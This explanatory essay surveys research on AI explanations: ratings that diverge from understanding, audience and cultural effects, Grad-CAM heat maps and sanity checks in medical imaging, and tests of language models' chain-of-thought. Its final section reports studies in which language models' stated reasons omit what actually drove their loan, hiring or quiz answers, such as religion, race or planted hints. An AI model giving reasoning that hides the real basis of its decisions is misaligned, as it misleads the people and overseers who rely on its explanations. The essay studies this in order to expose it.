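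The bank might also try twenty wordings and keep the one with the highest rating. This would select for anything that raises ratings, including a confident tone and a familiar "because". It would bias the tool toward text that resembles an explanation, even if nobody at the bank intended to mislead applicants. Developers also use people's ratings to train language models, which can introduce the same bias.

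In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) showed people a program that labelled restaurant reviews as positive or negative by adding up a score for each word. Some people saw the importance of each word as a heat map, and others saw the same numbers as a bar chart. People with the heat map felt better able to predict the program's behaviour, but the format had no detectable effect on how often they predicted it correctly. The heat map also scored lower for trust, so a designer's choice of format would depend on whether they went by felt predictability or trust.

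In another part of the experiment, the researchers added random noise to the word scores. Participants then made fewer correct predictions but felt just as able to predict the program as before, so their ratings alone would not have revealed the decline.

Some researchers want to predict satisfaction so that they need fewer user studies. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025) analyses ratings from 206 people, who scored counterfactuals on overall satisfaction and seven other qualities, such as feasibility, completeness and trust. These ratings can help designers see why people like an explanation, but the other seven scores are opinions too, so an explanation that only seems complete could do well on all of them.

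### What ratings can show

Ratings are easier to collect than test results. People can respond to a few standard statements in a minute, and the same statements work for almost any tool, whereas a test of understanding needs new questions with known answers for each system. Ratings also measure whether people accept an explanation, which matters because an explanation that nobody accepts will go unused. Schuff and colleagues draw a comparison with a study of university teaching, in which students in active classes learned more than students in lectures but felt they had learned less. A teacher who looked only at exam results would not know why students were resisting the better method.

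Ratings are also a reasonable way to choose between explanations that inform people equally well. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), participants adjusted the six settings of a simulated egg cooker with help from an optimisation program. The program's explanations were all truthful and came as pictures, rules or ordinary language. The format made no detectable difference to participants' performance or comprehension. The paper concludes that designers can follow users' preferences in such cases. That seems right, as long as someone has first tested comprehension in a study large enough to detect a difference that matters.

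Better questionnaires can help, within limits. Schuff and colleagues used interviews, expert review and a trial with 200 people to develop a questionnaire of six statements about predictability. In the restaurant study, people who scored higher on it predicted the program somewhat better once the analysis accounted for trust and other factors, while people with more trust predicted it worse. Without those adjustments, however, the correlation between how predictable people found the program and how often they predicted it correctly was only 0.05, so one person's score gives almost no information about what that person can predict.

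Whether ratings are informative may also depend on whether the explanation is faithful. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify curves. A coloured overlay marked the part of each curve that supposedly determined the classification, and the researchers shifted it to cover 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the part that actually did. People's ratings of the explanations were related to how accurately they predicted the AI's classifications only in the group whose overlays were fully correct. This result was exploratory, but it is a problem for anyone who relies on ratings, because users of real tools usually can't tell how correct an explanation is.

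In the chess paper, Shymanski and colleagues recommend comparing a new explanation with a placebic one rather than with no explanation. The bank could send some test readers the letter with the points for income and savings, and others the sentence about not qualifying, then ask both groups whether 3,000 euros more in savings would have been enough. If the first group's answers are no more accurate, the numbers in the letter have not helped, even if people rate the letter highly.

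## The same explanations shown to different audiences

The bank's choice of test readers could determine which of its two letters does better. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, people with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately, so a letter that works for the bank's analysts may not work for its applicants. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, showed identical explanations to people with and without a background in AI.

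### Three robots and two audiences

Participants imagined being space explorers who could not leave a protective dome. They relied on robots to fetch their only food from a depot beyond a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. Six videos showed three robots succeeding and failing at this. The robots made identical moves because the same program controlled them. The program had learned to estimate how much future reward each possible action would bring in each situation. It always chose the action with the highest estimate, called a Q-value.

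The robots differed only in the text that accompanied their moves. The first gave reasons in ordinary language. The second just stated each action, as in "I will move right." The third displayed its current Q-values without labeling what the numbers meant or which actions they belonged to.

One group was 96 undergraduates taking an AI course at an American university, and the other was 83 American crowd workers who knew nothing about programming or AI. The groups were similar in age and education. Everyone ranked the three robots on five measures and explained each ranking in writing. In the table, ">" marks a statistically significant preference and "=" marks no statistically significant preference.

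| Measure | AI students | People without an AI background |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | Reasons > statements > numbers | Reasons = statements > numbers |
| Confidence in the robot | Reasons > statements = numbers | Reasons = statements > numbers |
| Intelligence | Reasons > numbers > statements | No preference |
| Friendliness | Reasons > statements > numbers | Reasons > statements > numbers |
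| Willingness to give it a second chance | Reasons > statements = numbers | Reasons = statements > numbers |

The students preferred reasons on every measure. The other group liked bare statements about as much as reasons, except on friendliness. This surprised the researchers, who had included the statements as a baseline with no explanatory value, since viewers could already see each move. But some people without an AI background found it reassuring that the robot's words matched its movements, because this showed them that "nothing crazy is going on".

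### Why the numbers impressed people

The students found the numbers harder to understand than the statements, yet they judged the robot that gave numbers to be more intelligent. Their comments linked mathematics with sound reasoning. One wrote that this robot was evidently calculating something, though its method was unclear, while the robot that gave statements showed no sign of a method. Many also thought they could use the numbers later to find out why the robot had failed.

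Some people without an AI background were impressed by the numbers because they could not understand them, which they took as a sign of a higher intelligence. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [the] output, I deemed it to be intelligent." Others associated numbers with precision and words with subjectivity.

Ehsan and colleagues call this "unwarranted faith in numbers" and attribute it to mental shortcuts, but the description fits some of the comments better than others. No robot was more intelligent than the others, since they all ran the same program. But the students were right that a calculation lay behind the moves, and a few even worked out that the robot chose the action with the highest number. The numbers were the most faithful of the explanations that tried to do more than name the move. The reasons came from a separate language network designed to sound plausible, much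 as in the earlier *Frogger* project. The students' main mistake was to think that the numbers would help them diagnose failures. A Q-value shows that the program rated one action above another, but not why it had learned to do so.

The evidence of misplaced faith is weaker for the group without an AI background. This group ranked the numbers last on every measure except intelligence, where they had no preference. Some of them admired the numbers in their comments, but it is unclear how many did.

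The study also measured only opinions, without testing whether participants could predict a robot's next move. The students and crowd workers may have differed in other ways, such as how much they used technology, so AI training might not explain all of the contrast.

### Harm without intent to deceive

*Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) uses an early version of the robot study to introduce the term "explainability pitfall" for this kind of problem. A pitfall is a harmful effect of an explanation that its designers neither intended nor expected, such as misplaced trust or overestimating what a system can do. The paper contrasts pitfalls with dark patterns, which are designs that deliberately trick people. The researchers displayed the Q-values in good faith, but a company that knew how numbers impress people could display manipulated ones to win trust.

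Pitfalls depend on how people react to an explanation, so designers may discover them only after people have used it. Ehsan and Riedl therefore don't accept a lack of intent as an excuse, and want designers to look for pitfalls in advance.

The distinction is useful but can be hard to apply to an organisation. Suppose the bank adds figures to its refusal letters because letters with figures get higher ratings, and nobody there realises at first that the figures impress people who can't interpret them. If an analyst later finds out and the bank keeps the figures anyway, the effect is no longer unintended, even though the letter hasn't changed. The robot study is only a partial example of a pitfall, because people misjudged the robots but didn't act on their judgments.

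The proposed remedies aim to make people think before they accept an explanation. Designers could add what-if questions, train users with examples of faulty numbers, or point out where a system's design doesn't fit its use. Ehsan and colleagues imagine a lending officer in South Asia using an AI system trained on North American data. An officer who knew this might overrule the system if it denied a loan to a wealthy farmer with an unusual kind of income. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that constant careful thinking makes people less satisfied, and they did not test the remedies on the robots' audiences.

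### Knowledge of AI and tested understanding

Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, did test understanding, with 410 human resources (HR) managers in Germany. The managers saw a mock-up of a commercial system that ranks job applicants. The ranking looked odd because the top applicant had a much lower skill match than those below. Each manager judged the mock-up first without an explanation and then with one of three: a list of important features, counterfactuals or a summary of the ranking criteria.

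For each version, the managers answered yes, no or "you can't tell" to five statements, such as "The person in second place has more suitable skills." Random guessing would average 1.67 correct answers. The table shows the average number of correct answers before and after the explanation, grouped by how highly the managers had rated their own knowledge of AI.

| Explanation added | Low self-rating | Medium self-rating | High self-rating |
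|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | **1.98 → 3.35** |
| Counterfactuals | **2.93 → 2.36** | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| Ranking criteria | **2.73 → 2.17** | **2.68 → 2.20** | **2.48 → 2.04** |

Only the changes in bold were statistically significant. The list of features helped managers who rated their knowledge highly, and the ranking criteria made every group's answers worse. Yet all three explanations raised managers' overall ratings of the system, which covered qualities such as trustworthiness and usefulness. The contrast is clearest for managers with a medium self-rating who saw the ranking criteria, whose ratings of the system rose by about half a point while their test scores fell by about the same amount.

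Part of the large gain in the top right corner may be a return to normal, because those managers were assigned to that explanation at random and happened to start with the lowest score in the table. But they finished well above the managers with high self-ratings who saw the other explanations (3.35 against 2.55 and 2.04), which suggests that the list did help. The declines are harder to interpret because everyone saw the plain version first and may have been tired or bored by the time they saw the second.

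The self-ratings are a poor measure of knowledge. Managers who claimed to know the most about AI scored lowest on the plain version, which Kalff and Simbeck read as a sign of overconfidence. Years of experience were a better guide in Kaur and colleagues' survey. To learn what an audience can understand, designers should therefore test people or ask about their experience rather than rely on self-ratings.

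### Where the participants come from

Most of what researchers know about audiences comes from a few rich countries. Peters and Carman (2024), in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 206 user studies of AI explanations published between January 2012 and July 2022. Ninety-nine did not report where their participants came from. Among the other 107 studies, 87 tested only people from WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) countries, which have about 12% of the world's population. Nine tested only people from other countries, and 11 tested both. The most common countries were the United States (53 studies), the United Kingdom (13) and Germany (12).

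Peters and Carman also checked how widely the researchers had generalised. In 75 of the 107 studies, at least one conclusion went beyond the people tested, for example by referring to "users" or "humans" in general. Of these 75 studies, 63 had only WEIRD participants, and 56 covered a single country or region. Studies with broad conclusions did not have noticeably more diverse participants than the rest. Of the 206 studies, 193 showed no sign that the researchers had considered whether culture might affect their results.

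The count of broad conclusions partly reflects how researchers word their findings. One of the examples comes from Warren and colleagues' drink-driving experiment, which found that users "understand" changes in categories more readily than changes in numbers. Peters and Carman would have accepted the same sentence with "understood". They acknowledge that a broad conclusion can be justified if the researchers have good reason to think that culture makes no difference. The figures on participants are stronger evidence of a gap because they don't depend on wording. The review covered only publications in English, so it may have missed research from countries such as China.

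### What culture might change

Psychologists have found cultural differences in how people explain behaviour. Participants in the United States tended to explain what someone did by that person's character, beliefs or wishes, while participants in India, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and China referred more to social roles, rules and circumstances. For example, someone might explain a bank robbery by the robber's greed or by economic hardship. In other experiments, when a situation was unclear, Malaysian participants preferred more detailed explanations and American participants preferred simpler ones. This finding is relevant to Miller's survey, which reports a preference for simple causes as a general human tendency. Peters and Carman include a sentence from that survey among their examples of broad conclusions.

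Peters and Carman argue that most AI explanations suit the American preference for internal reasons because they describe what happens inside the system, often in mental terms. One learning app told users, "Wiski thinks your current level matches that of this exercise!" For people who prefer external reasons, Peters and Carman suggest saying instead that the exercise had matched most other users at the same level. None of the 206 studies they reviewed had compared the two kinds of explanation.

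This hypothesis is reasonable, but the psychological experiments were about human behaviour, and their findings may not apply to explanations of machine decisions. Someone who explains a robbery by hardship won't necessarily want a different explanation of a credit score than other people do. A feature attribution is also hard to classify, since it describes how a model works but refers to an applicant's circumstances, such as income and savings. The learning app's two messages make different claims. The second is faithful only if the app used other people's results, so designers can't treat it as a rewording of the first.

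A project described by the university network WUN (2026) will examine whether simple explanations help ordinary people in different cultures decide when to trust generative AI. That would be more useful to know than which explanations people prefer, though people can learn when to trust a system without understanding how it works.

Until such results exist, tailoring explanations by country risks relying on stereotypes. Language models could increase this risk because they can easily adapt a letter to each reader's nationality. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared advice from three leading models with the values people in each country expressed in the World Values Survey. Japanese respondents were relatively individualist, but all three models gave advice suited to a more group-oriented society. For Nigeria and India, the advice was more individualist than respondents'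 values.

### Tailoring explanations to the recipient

Even people in the same audience want different things from an explanation. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), about 700 people gave reasons for preferring some explanations over others, and 77 mentioned comparisons. Some wanted an explanation to focus on them alone, because "everyone has different personal context", while others liked to see how they compared with other people. A bank could use such preferences to decide whether a letter should mention a comparison group, but an attribution depends on a comparison group whether or not the letter mentions it.

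People can perform worse with the kind of explanation they prefer. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) compared explanations in words, maps of important features and decision trees. The 30 participants clearly preferred words, but they made more mistakes in a row with words than with decision trees. The paper still recommends words for most people, because they were quicker to use than trees and led to better performance than maps. Where repeated mistakes would have serious consequences, trees may be the better choice.

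Another option is to tailor explanations to personal traits. Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, tested whether such traits predict understanding. They gave 149 people 20 minutes to check an AI system that flagged toxic comments. LIME explanations highlighted the ten words that mattered most in each comment. Participants then took a 15-point test on how the system worked.

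Gender, previous experience with AI and four of the five personality traits in a standard questionnaire did not significantly predict the test scores. Older people scored lower, by about 1.7 points for a 30-year difference in age. People who scored higher on openness, meaning curiosity and interest in new ideas, also did slightly worse. Age and all five personality traits together accounted for only about 11% of the variation in scores. How well people said they understood the system was almost unrelated to their test scores, with a correlation of 0.01.

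Nimmo and colleagues conclude that ordinary users may be more alike than different, and question whether personalising explanations by such fine details is worthwhile. Their results are a good reason not to collect personality data for refusal letters. The result for openness is uncertain because the short questionnaire they used is less reliable for that trait. The finding about experience applies only to beginners, since nobody rated their experience above 6 out of 10.

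But the experiment can't show whether tailoring works, because everyone saw the same kind of explanation. Tailoring helps only if different people do best with different explanations, and a trait could affect which explanation suits someone best even if it didn't predict scores on the one kind tested. The HR experiment came closer to testing this. Its list of features significantly helped only managers with high self-ratings, which is some evidence for tailoring. The ranking criteria lowered scores at every level of self-rating, so a designer should improve or drop them for everyone.

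Designers could also let recipients choose which explanation they see. Ehsan and colleagues suggest giving reasons in words and letting people expand them to see the numbers behind them. That would suit both a passenger and an engineer, but it relies on people knowing which explanation they need, and Xuan and colleagues' participants often didn't. Their Explanation Navigator instead matched the explanation to the question, which didn't require knowing the person's age, personality or nationality.

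## Heat maps that look right on medical images

A heat map can mark the right place on a medical scan without showing what the model used there to make its diagnosis. Doctors know where a disease usually appears, so they can judge whether the map is plausible. If the coloured area covers the cloudy patch that a radiologist would point to, the diagnosis appears well founded, but the match doesn't establish that.

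### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) was the most common method, used in 20 of the studies.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed Grad-CAM for convolutional neural networks, which process an image in layers. Each layer has many channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers that records how strongly the network detected one pattern at each place in the image. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer. The patterns there are complex, such as parts of objects, but the grids still record where they are.

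The method takes the network's score for one answer, such as pneumonia, and calculates its gradients, which here show how much the score would change if each number in a channel rose slightly. Averaging them over the grid gives each channel a single weight:

αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Here y is the score for pneumonia, Aₖ(i, j) is the number in row i and column j of channel k, and Z is the number of squares in the grid. Grad-CAM then multiplies each channel by its weight, adds up the channels and replaces every negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU:

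map = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ )

Suppose a network has only two channels and divides a chest X-ray into four squares. One channel detects cloudy patches and has a weight of 0.5. The other detects clear lung and has a weight of −0.5.

| Square | Cloudy patches | Clear lung | Weighted sum | Value on the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 0 | 3 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Upper right | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Lower left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
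| Lower right | 1 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 |

The map shows one bright spot at the lower left. The weighted sums add up to −1, so the evidence against pneumonia outweighs the evidence for it, but a reader can't tell this from the map.

### Choices that make the map readable

Selvaraju and colleagues dropped the negative values because these probably belong to other objects in the picture. When the researchers kept them, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the intended object and were worse at locating it. Dropping them makes sense for finding a cat in a photograph, but a doctor weighing a diagnosis might want to see the evidence against it.

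The grid is also coarse. It had 14 × 14 squares in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, so each square would be 2.5 cm across on a chest X-ray 35 cm wide. Software stretches the grid to the size of the image and blends neighbouring values, producing smooth outlines that look more precise than the grid is.

Someone also has to choose a heat map's colours and cut-offs. *An interpretable ultrasound-based deep learning system for early breast cancer* rescaled its maps to run from 0 to 1 and called the areas with higher values "hotspots", without giving a numerical threshold. When every map is rescaled separately, its strongest point gets the brightest colour even if the evidence there is weak. Selvaraju and colleagues drew boxes around objects by keeping everything above 15% of a map's maximum. A higher cut-off would have produced smaller boxes from the same maps.

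### Replacing the model's weights with random ones

Researchers have often considered how good the pictures look when designing heat-map methods. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test that doesn't depend on appearance. It replaces a model's learned weights with random numbers. This erases what the model learned, so a heat map that reflected that learning should change.

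They tried this on several networks, including a large one trained to recognise objects in photographs. They randomised that network block by block, starting at the output, and compared each new map with the original.

| Method | How it works | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Shows how much each pixel affects the score | The map changed (pass) |
| Grad-CAM | Weights the channels of the last convolutional layer | The map changed (pass) |
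| Guided backpropagation | Calculates gradients but discards negative values at each layer | The map stayed almost the same (fail) |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation | The map stayed almost the same (fail) |
| Gradient × Input and integrated gradients | Multiply gradients by the pixel values, or by their difference from a blank image | The signs changed, but the object remained visible (mixed) |

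The result is mixed because multiplying by the pixel values lets the original picture show through, even when the gradients are random. In one example, people could still make out a bird after several blocks of the network had lost everything they had learned.

The failure of Guided Grad-CAM is more awkward because Selvaraju and colleagues introduced it to add fine detail to their coarse maps. On a photograph of a cat, it highlighted the stripes and pointed ears, which seemed to explain why the network had classified the image as "tiger cat". If such detail remains when the network's weights are random, it comes largely from the photograph.

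Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard program that marks sharp changes in brightness. The detector uses no model and no training data, but its pictures looked very similar to those from guided backpropagation. To see how this can happen, suppose a very simple network processes the image through a window of 3 × 3 pixels. Across a uniform area, the network's response stays the same, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the response changes and a line appears on the map. People expect an object's outline to matter, so they easily take these lines for the basis of the model's decision.

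In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images, so the networks had to memorise meaningless answers. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as evidence for the network's answer. Adebayo and colleagues argue that if a map stayed the same after someone had assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random, it couldn't explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

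Later researchers found problems with the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the test's result depends on the images and the task as well as the method. In a picture of a single object, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object, so their maps may differ little. The researchers therefore made images that contained both a digit and a shape, and trained one model to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that results can depend on how the weights are randomised.

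A method that fails the original test may therefore still reflect the model in other settings. Passing can show that a map depends on the model's weights, but not that it represents them correctly. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a newer kind of image model and took the large changes in its maps as a sign that they show what the model sees. But a program that used the weights only as the seed for a random pattern would also pass.

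### Why a map in the right place proves little

Suppose a model has learned to recognise a collapsed lung by the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat it. The tube lies next to the collapsed lung, so a coarse heat map would mark roughly the area where a radiologist would look. The radiologist would approve of the map, but the model would miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

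Judging maps by appearance creates a selection bias. If developers try several methods, layers and cut-offs and keep the maps that doctors find sensible, they will end up with maps that look sensible whether or not the model is sound.

Some medical papers still treat a sensible-looking heat map as proof of what the model relied on. *Different BI-RADS breast cancer diagnosis using MobileNetV1 and vision transformer* (February 2026) found that the maps for malignant mammograms highlighted masses and clusters of calcium deposits, as radiologists' annotations did. The paper concludes that the model relied on medically relevant patterns rather than visual artefacts. The match is somewhat encouraging, since a map centred on a label in the corner would have been a bad sign. But the area around a mass also contains textures and brightness levels that come from the imaging machine, and the map can't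 show whether the model used these or the mass itself.

Other studies measure the overlap between a map and a doctor's markings. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* compared Grad-CAM maps of 912 CT images with radiologists' tumour outlines. The average overlap, calculated as the area inside both divided by the area inside either, was 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect match. This helps in judging whether the map can locate a tumour, but as a test of the explanation it measures plausibility.

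### Could clinicians spot a biased model?

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether heat maps help clinicians when a model is systematically biased, meaning consistently wrong about some kind of patient. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

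Two cases came without AI predictions, to measure how well the clinicians did alone. Three came with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a biased one, such as one that rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. The last case came with advice from an imaginary colleague instead. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

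Without AI, the clinicians got 73.0% of the diagnoses right. The table shows how far each kind of help moved them from that figure.

| Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased models. The 95% confidence interval for their effect ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a modest benefit is possible. Even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians about four points worse off than with no AI.

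This isn't surprising for a bias about age, which has no single location on an X-ray. A heat map could at best hint at the bias by marking bones or other tissue that changes with age. The clinician would then have to notice the odd location, guess what it meant and overrule the prediction. Each clinician also saw only three biased predictions, and someone who used the same model for months might notice a pattern.

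### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies disagree with one another. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed studies of all kinds of explanation, though most used heat maps or other attributions. Explanations raised trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, and improved diagnostic decisions in 23 of 34. But the more careful studies in the review mostly found that heat maps added little to diagnostic accuracy beyond the AI's prediction.

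The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because it includes comparisons between explained AI and no AI. In one study, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction alone, and 88.5% with the prediction and heat maps. The gain from adding heat maps was not statistically significant, but the review lists the study as a positive result. When the explanations led neurosurgeons to change their minds, 31% of the changes were wrong.

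Only six studies directly tested safety, for example by checking whether clinicians resisted wrong advice. Two found a benefit, and both used explanations other than heat maps, such as similar cases or evidence for and against a diagnosis. The review also describes a larger experiment with 92 radiologists, in which heat maps did not reduce reliance on wrong suggestions. The review left this experiment out of its main count because it used hand-designed maps.

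Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) found in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* that heat maps could make people less accurate. They asked 94 radiographers and students to look for fractures and other abnormalities in X-rays of arms and hands. Participants judged each image first on its own and then with a Grad-CAM heat map. After seeing all the images from an examination, they got the AI's verdict with a confidence percentage. When there was an abnormality, accuracy fell from 65.9% to 57.6% after the heat map, then rose to 72.4% after the verdict.

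The model was right about only 12 of the 21 examinations, and many participants viewed the X-rays on their phones. A more accurate model used in a proper reading room might give different results. The rise after the verdict is also harder to interpret than the fall, because participants had moved from judging single images to judging whole examinations.

A 2026 study in Milan is the best recent evidence in favour of heat maps. Filippo Pesapane and colleagues had six radiologists read 200 mammograms once without AI, once with AI recommendations, and once with recommendations and Grad-CAM heat maps. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category on a scale like the one radiologists use to rate how suspicious a mammogram looks. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, when radiologists saw wrong advice before deciding, they followed it 36.1%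 of the time without heat maps and 17.8% of the time with them. When they saw it after deciding, they changed a correct first reading in 33.9% of cases without heat maps and 17.2% with them.

That is a large improvement, but the heat maps may not explain all of it. Every radiologist saw them in the last round, after working with the faulty advice on the same mammograms. The researchers had also altered the model's recommendations. If the maps still came from the unaltered model, they would have fitted its original recommendation better than the false one, and that mismatch would have given the radiologists a clue. When a model makes a real mistake, its map shows whatever led to that mistake, so there may be no mismatch to notice.

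The order of the rounds is a problem in other positive studies too. In the lung CT study, three radiologists improved from 96.7% to 99.9% with heat maps, but they had already read the same scans without the maps. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a benefit among 50 dermatologists, who also saw the explanations on images they had previously diagnosed with AI support.

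In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* (October 2026), surgeons rated several ways of explaining an AI system and gave heat maps the lowest average satisfaction score. Some surgeons objected that the maps emphasised the most obvious anatomical boundaries rather than the neighbouring areas, where a mistake would be most dangerous.

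Marking some parts of an image may also draw attention away from the rest. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a July 2026 study in which the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI's prompts missed the cancers. Eye tracking showed that readers examined these cases less closely. A heat map could have a similar effect on the areas it leaves unmarked, although the prompts in this study were not explanations.

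Replacing pictures with words may not solve the problem. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students analysed chest X-rays with different kinds of AI explanation, and explanations in words led them to rely on the AI too much.

### One patient or thousands of images

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to make decisions about individual patients safer or less biased. A doctor treating one patient has only one heat map, and if it marks the expected place, the doctor can't tell whether the model used signs of the disease, a tube or a texture from the scanner. A mark in an unexpected place could mean that the model is wrong, that the map is inaccurate, or that the model found something real that the doctor missed.

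Ghassemi and colleagues would rather see the model tested thoroughly, both on patients like those in its training data and on patients from elsewhere. This seems right for deciding whether a hospital should use a model. A low error rate gives the doctor a better idea than a heat map of how far to trust the model, though it doesn't prove that the model is right about a particular patient.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply to critics of such methods. Heat maps are worth keeping partly because they can help developers find faults. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, warns that heat maps often highlight surgical staples, pen marks and traces of a particular scanner, which accompany a diagnosis in the training data but are not part of the disease. The review treats this as a way maps mislead clinicians,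 but if the model did rely on the staples, the map is correct and has revealed a serious fault. Selvaraju and colleagues had already listed finding bias in training data among the uses of Grad-CAM in 2016.

Developers can also test what a map suggests. If the maps for one hospital's scans keep highlighting a mark in the corner, developers can cover the mark and see whether the predictions change. That would give them direct evidence about the model, which a doctor with a patient waiting can rarely collect. Developers still need a heat map method whose output depends on the model's weights, and they can miss faults like the model's reliance on the chest drain, where the map highlights a place that nobody thinks to question.

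## Language models that explain their own decisions

Researchers can test a language model's explanation of its decision by changing one detail of the case, seeing whether the decision changes, and checking whether the model's stated reasons mention that detail.

A bank could have a language model decide on a loan and give its own reasons. Many models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text looks like a record of how the model reached its decision, and researchers often treat it as one. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought. About 22% based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the text reflects what the model computed. Among 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did so.

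### One sentence in a loan application

For *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues had seven language models act as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved one application and refused another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Both responses discussed the same debt-to-income ratio, and neither cited religion. The model described the ratio as too serious a concern to overcome in the refusal, but as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval.

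The ratio can't explain why the decisions differed, because it was the same in both applications. But one pair doesn't prove that religion made the difference, since a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs. So the researchers compared two versions of each of the 2,500 applications and counted the changed decisions in each direction. If religion had no effect, the changes would roughly cancel out. Instead, approval rates differed by 3.7 percentage points in favour of applicants with a minority religion. This would happen if, for example, 193 decisions changed in their favour and 100 changed against them, a surplus of 93 out of 2,500. Only 12.4% of the responses in the cases where the decision changed cited religion as a factor.

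Five of the seven models also approved women slightly more often than men, by about 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points, and mostly didn't cite gender. Two models approved formally worded applications 3.3 and 4.4 points more often. Another language model read a sample of applications and suggested which details to vary, so the researchers didn't have to think of them. The method can't find influences outside those suggestions, and rewriting an application may change more than the intended detail. A quality check removed 42% of the suggestions, but some flawed comparisons may have passed.

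Similar omissions occur in hiring. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found a setting in which Claude 4 Sonnet recommended Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often than white and male ones. For 63 résumés, changing the signals of race or gender changed the decision, but the model's reasoning didn't acknowledge race or gender in any of these cases.

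### How often the reasoning mentions a cue

Most tests of this kind use multiple-choice questions, because it is easy to see when an answer changes. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes the steps. The researcher asks a question and records the answer, then asks again with a cue that points to a different answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours C. Among the cases in which the model switches to C, the score is the share in which its reasoning mentions the cue. If 40 answers out of 100 switch to C and the reasoning mentions the professor in 10 of those 40, the score is 25%.

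Turpin and colleagues (2023) made this test well known with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. As one cue, they ordered the options in the prompt so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' reasoning never mentioned the pattern and instead justified whichever answer the model had picked.

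Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering. Chen and colleagues tested two of these in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another 2025 test, Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks the reasoning training.

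The two figures for DeepSeek-R1 show how much the score depends on the test. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an even larger contrast on logic puzzles, where the same model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A single percentage therefore can't describe how faithful a model's reasoning is in general. Scores also vary widely between models, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% in Young's 2026 tests of 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, according to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026). A model's training method predicted its score better than its size did.

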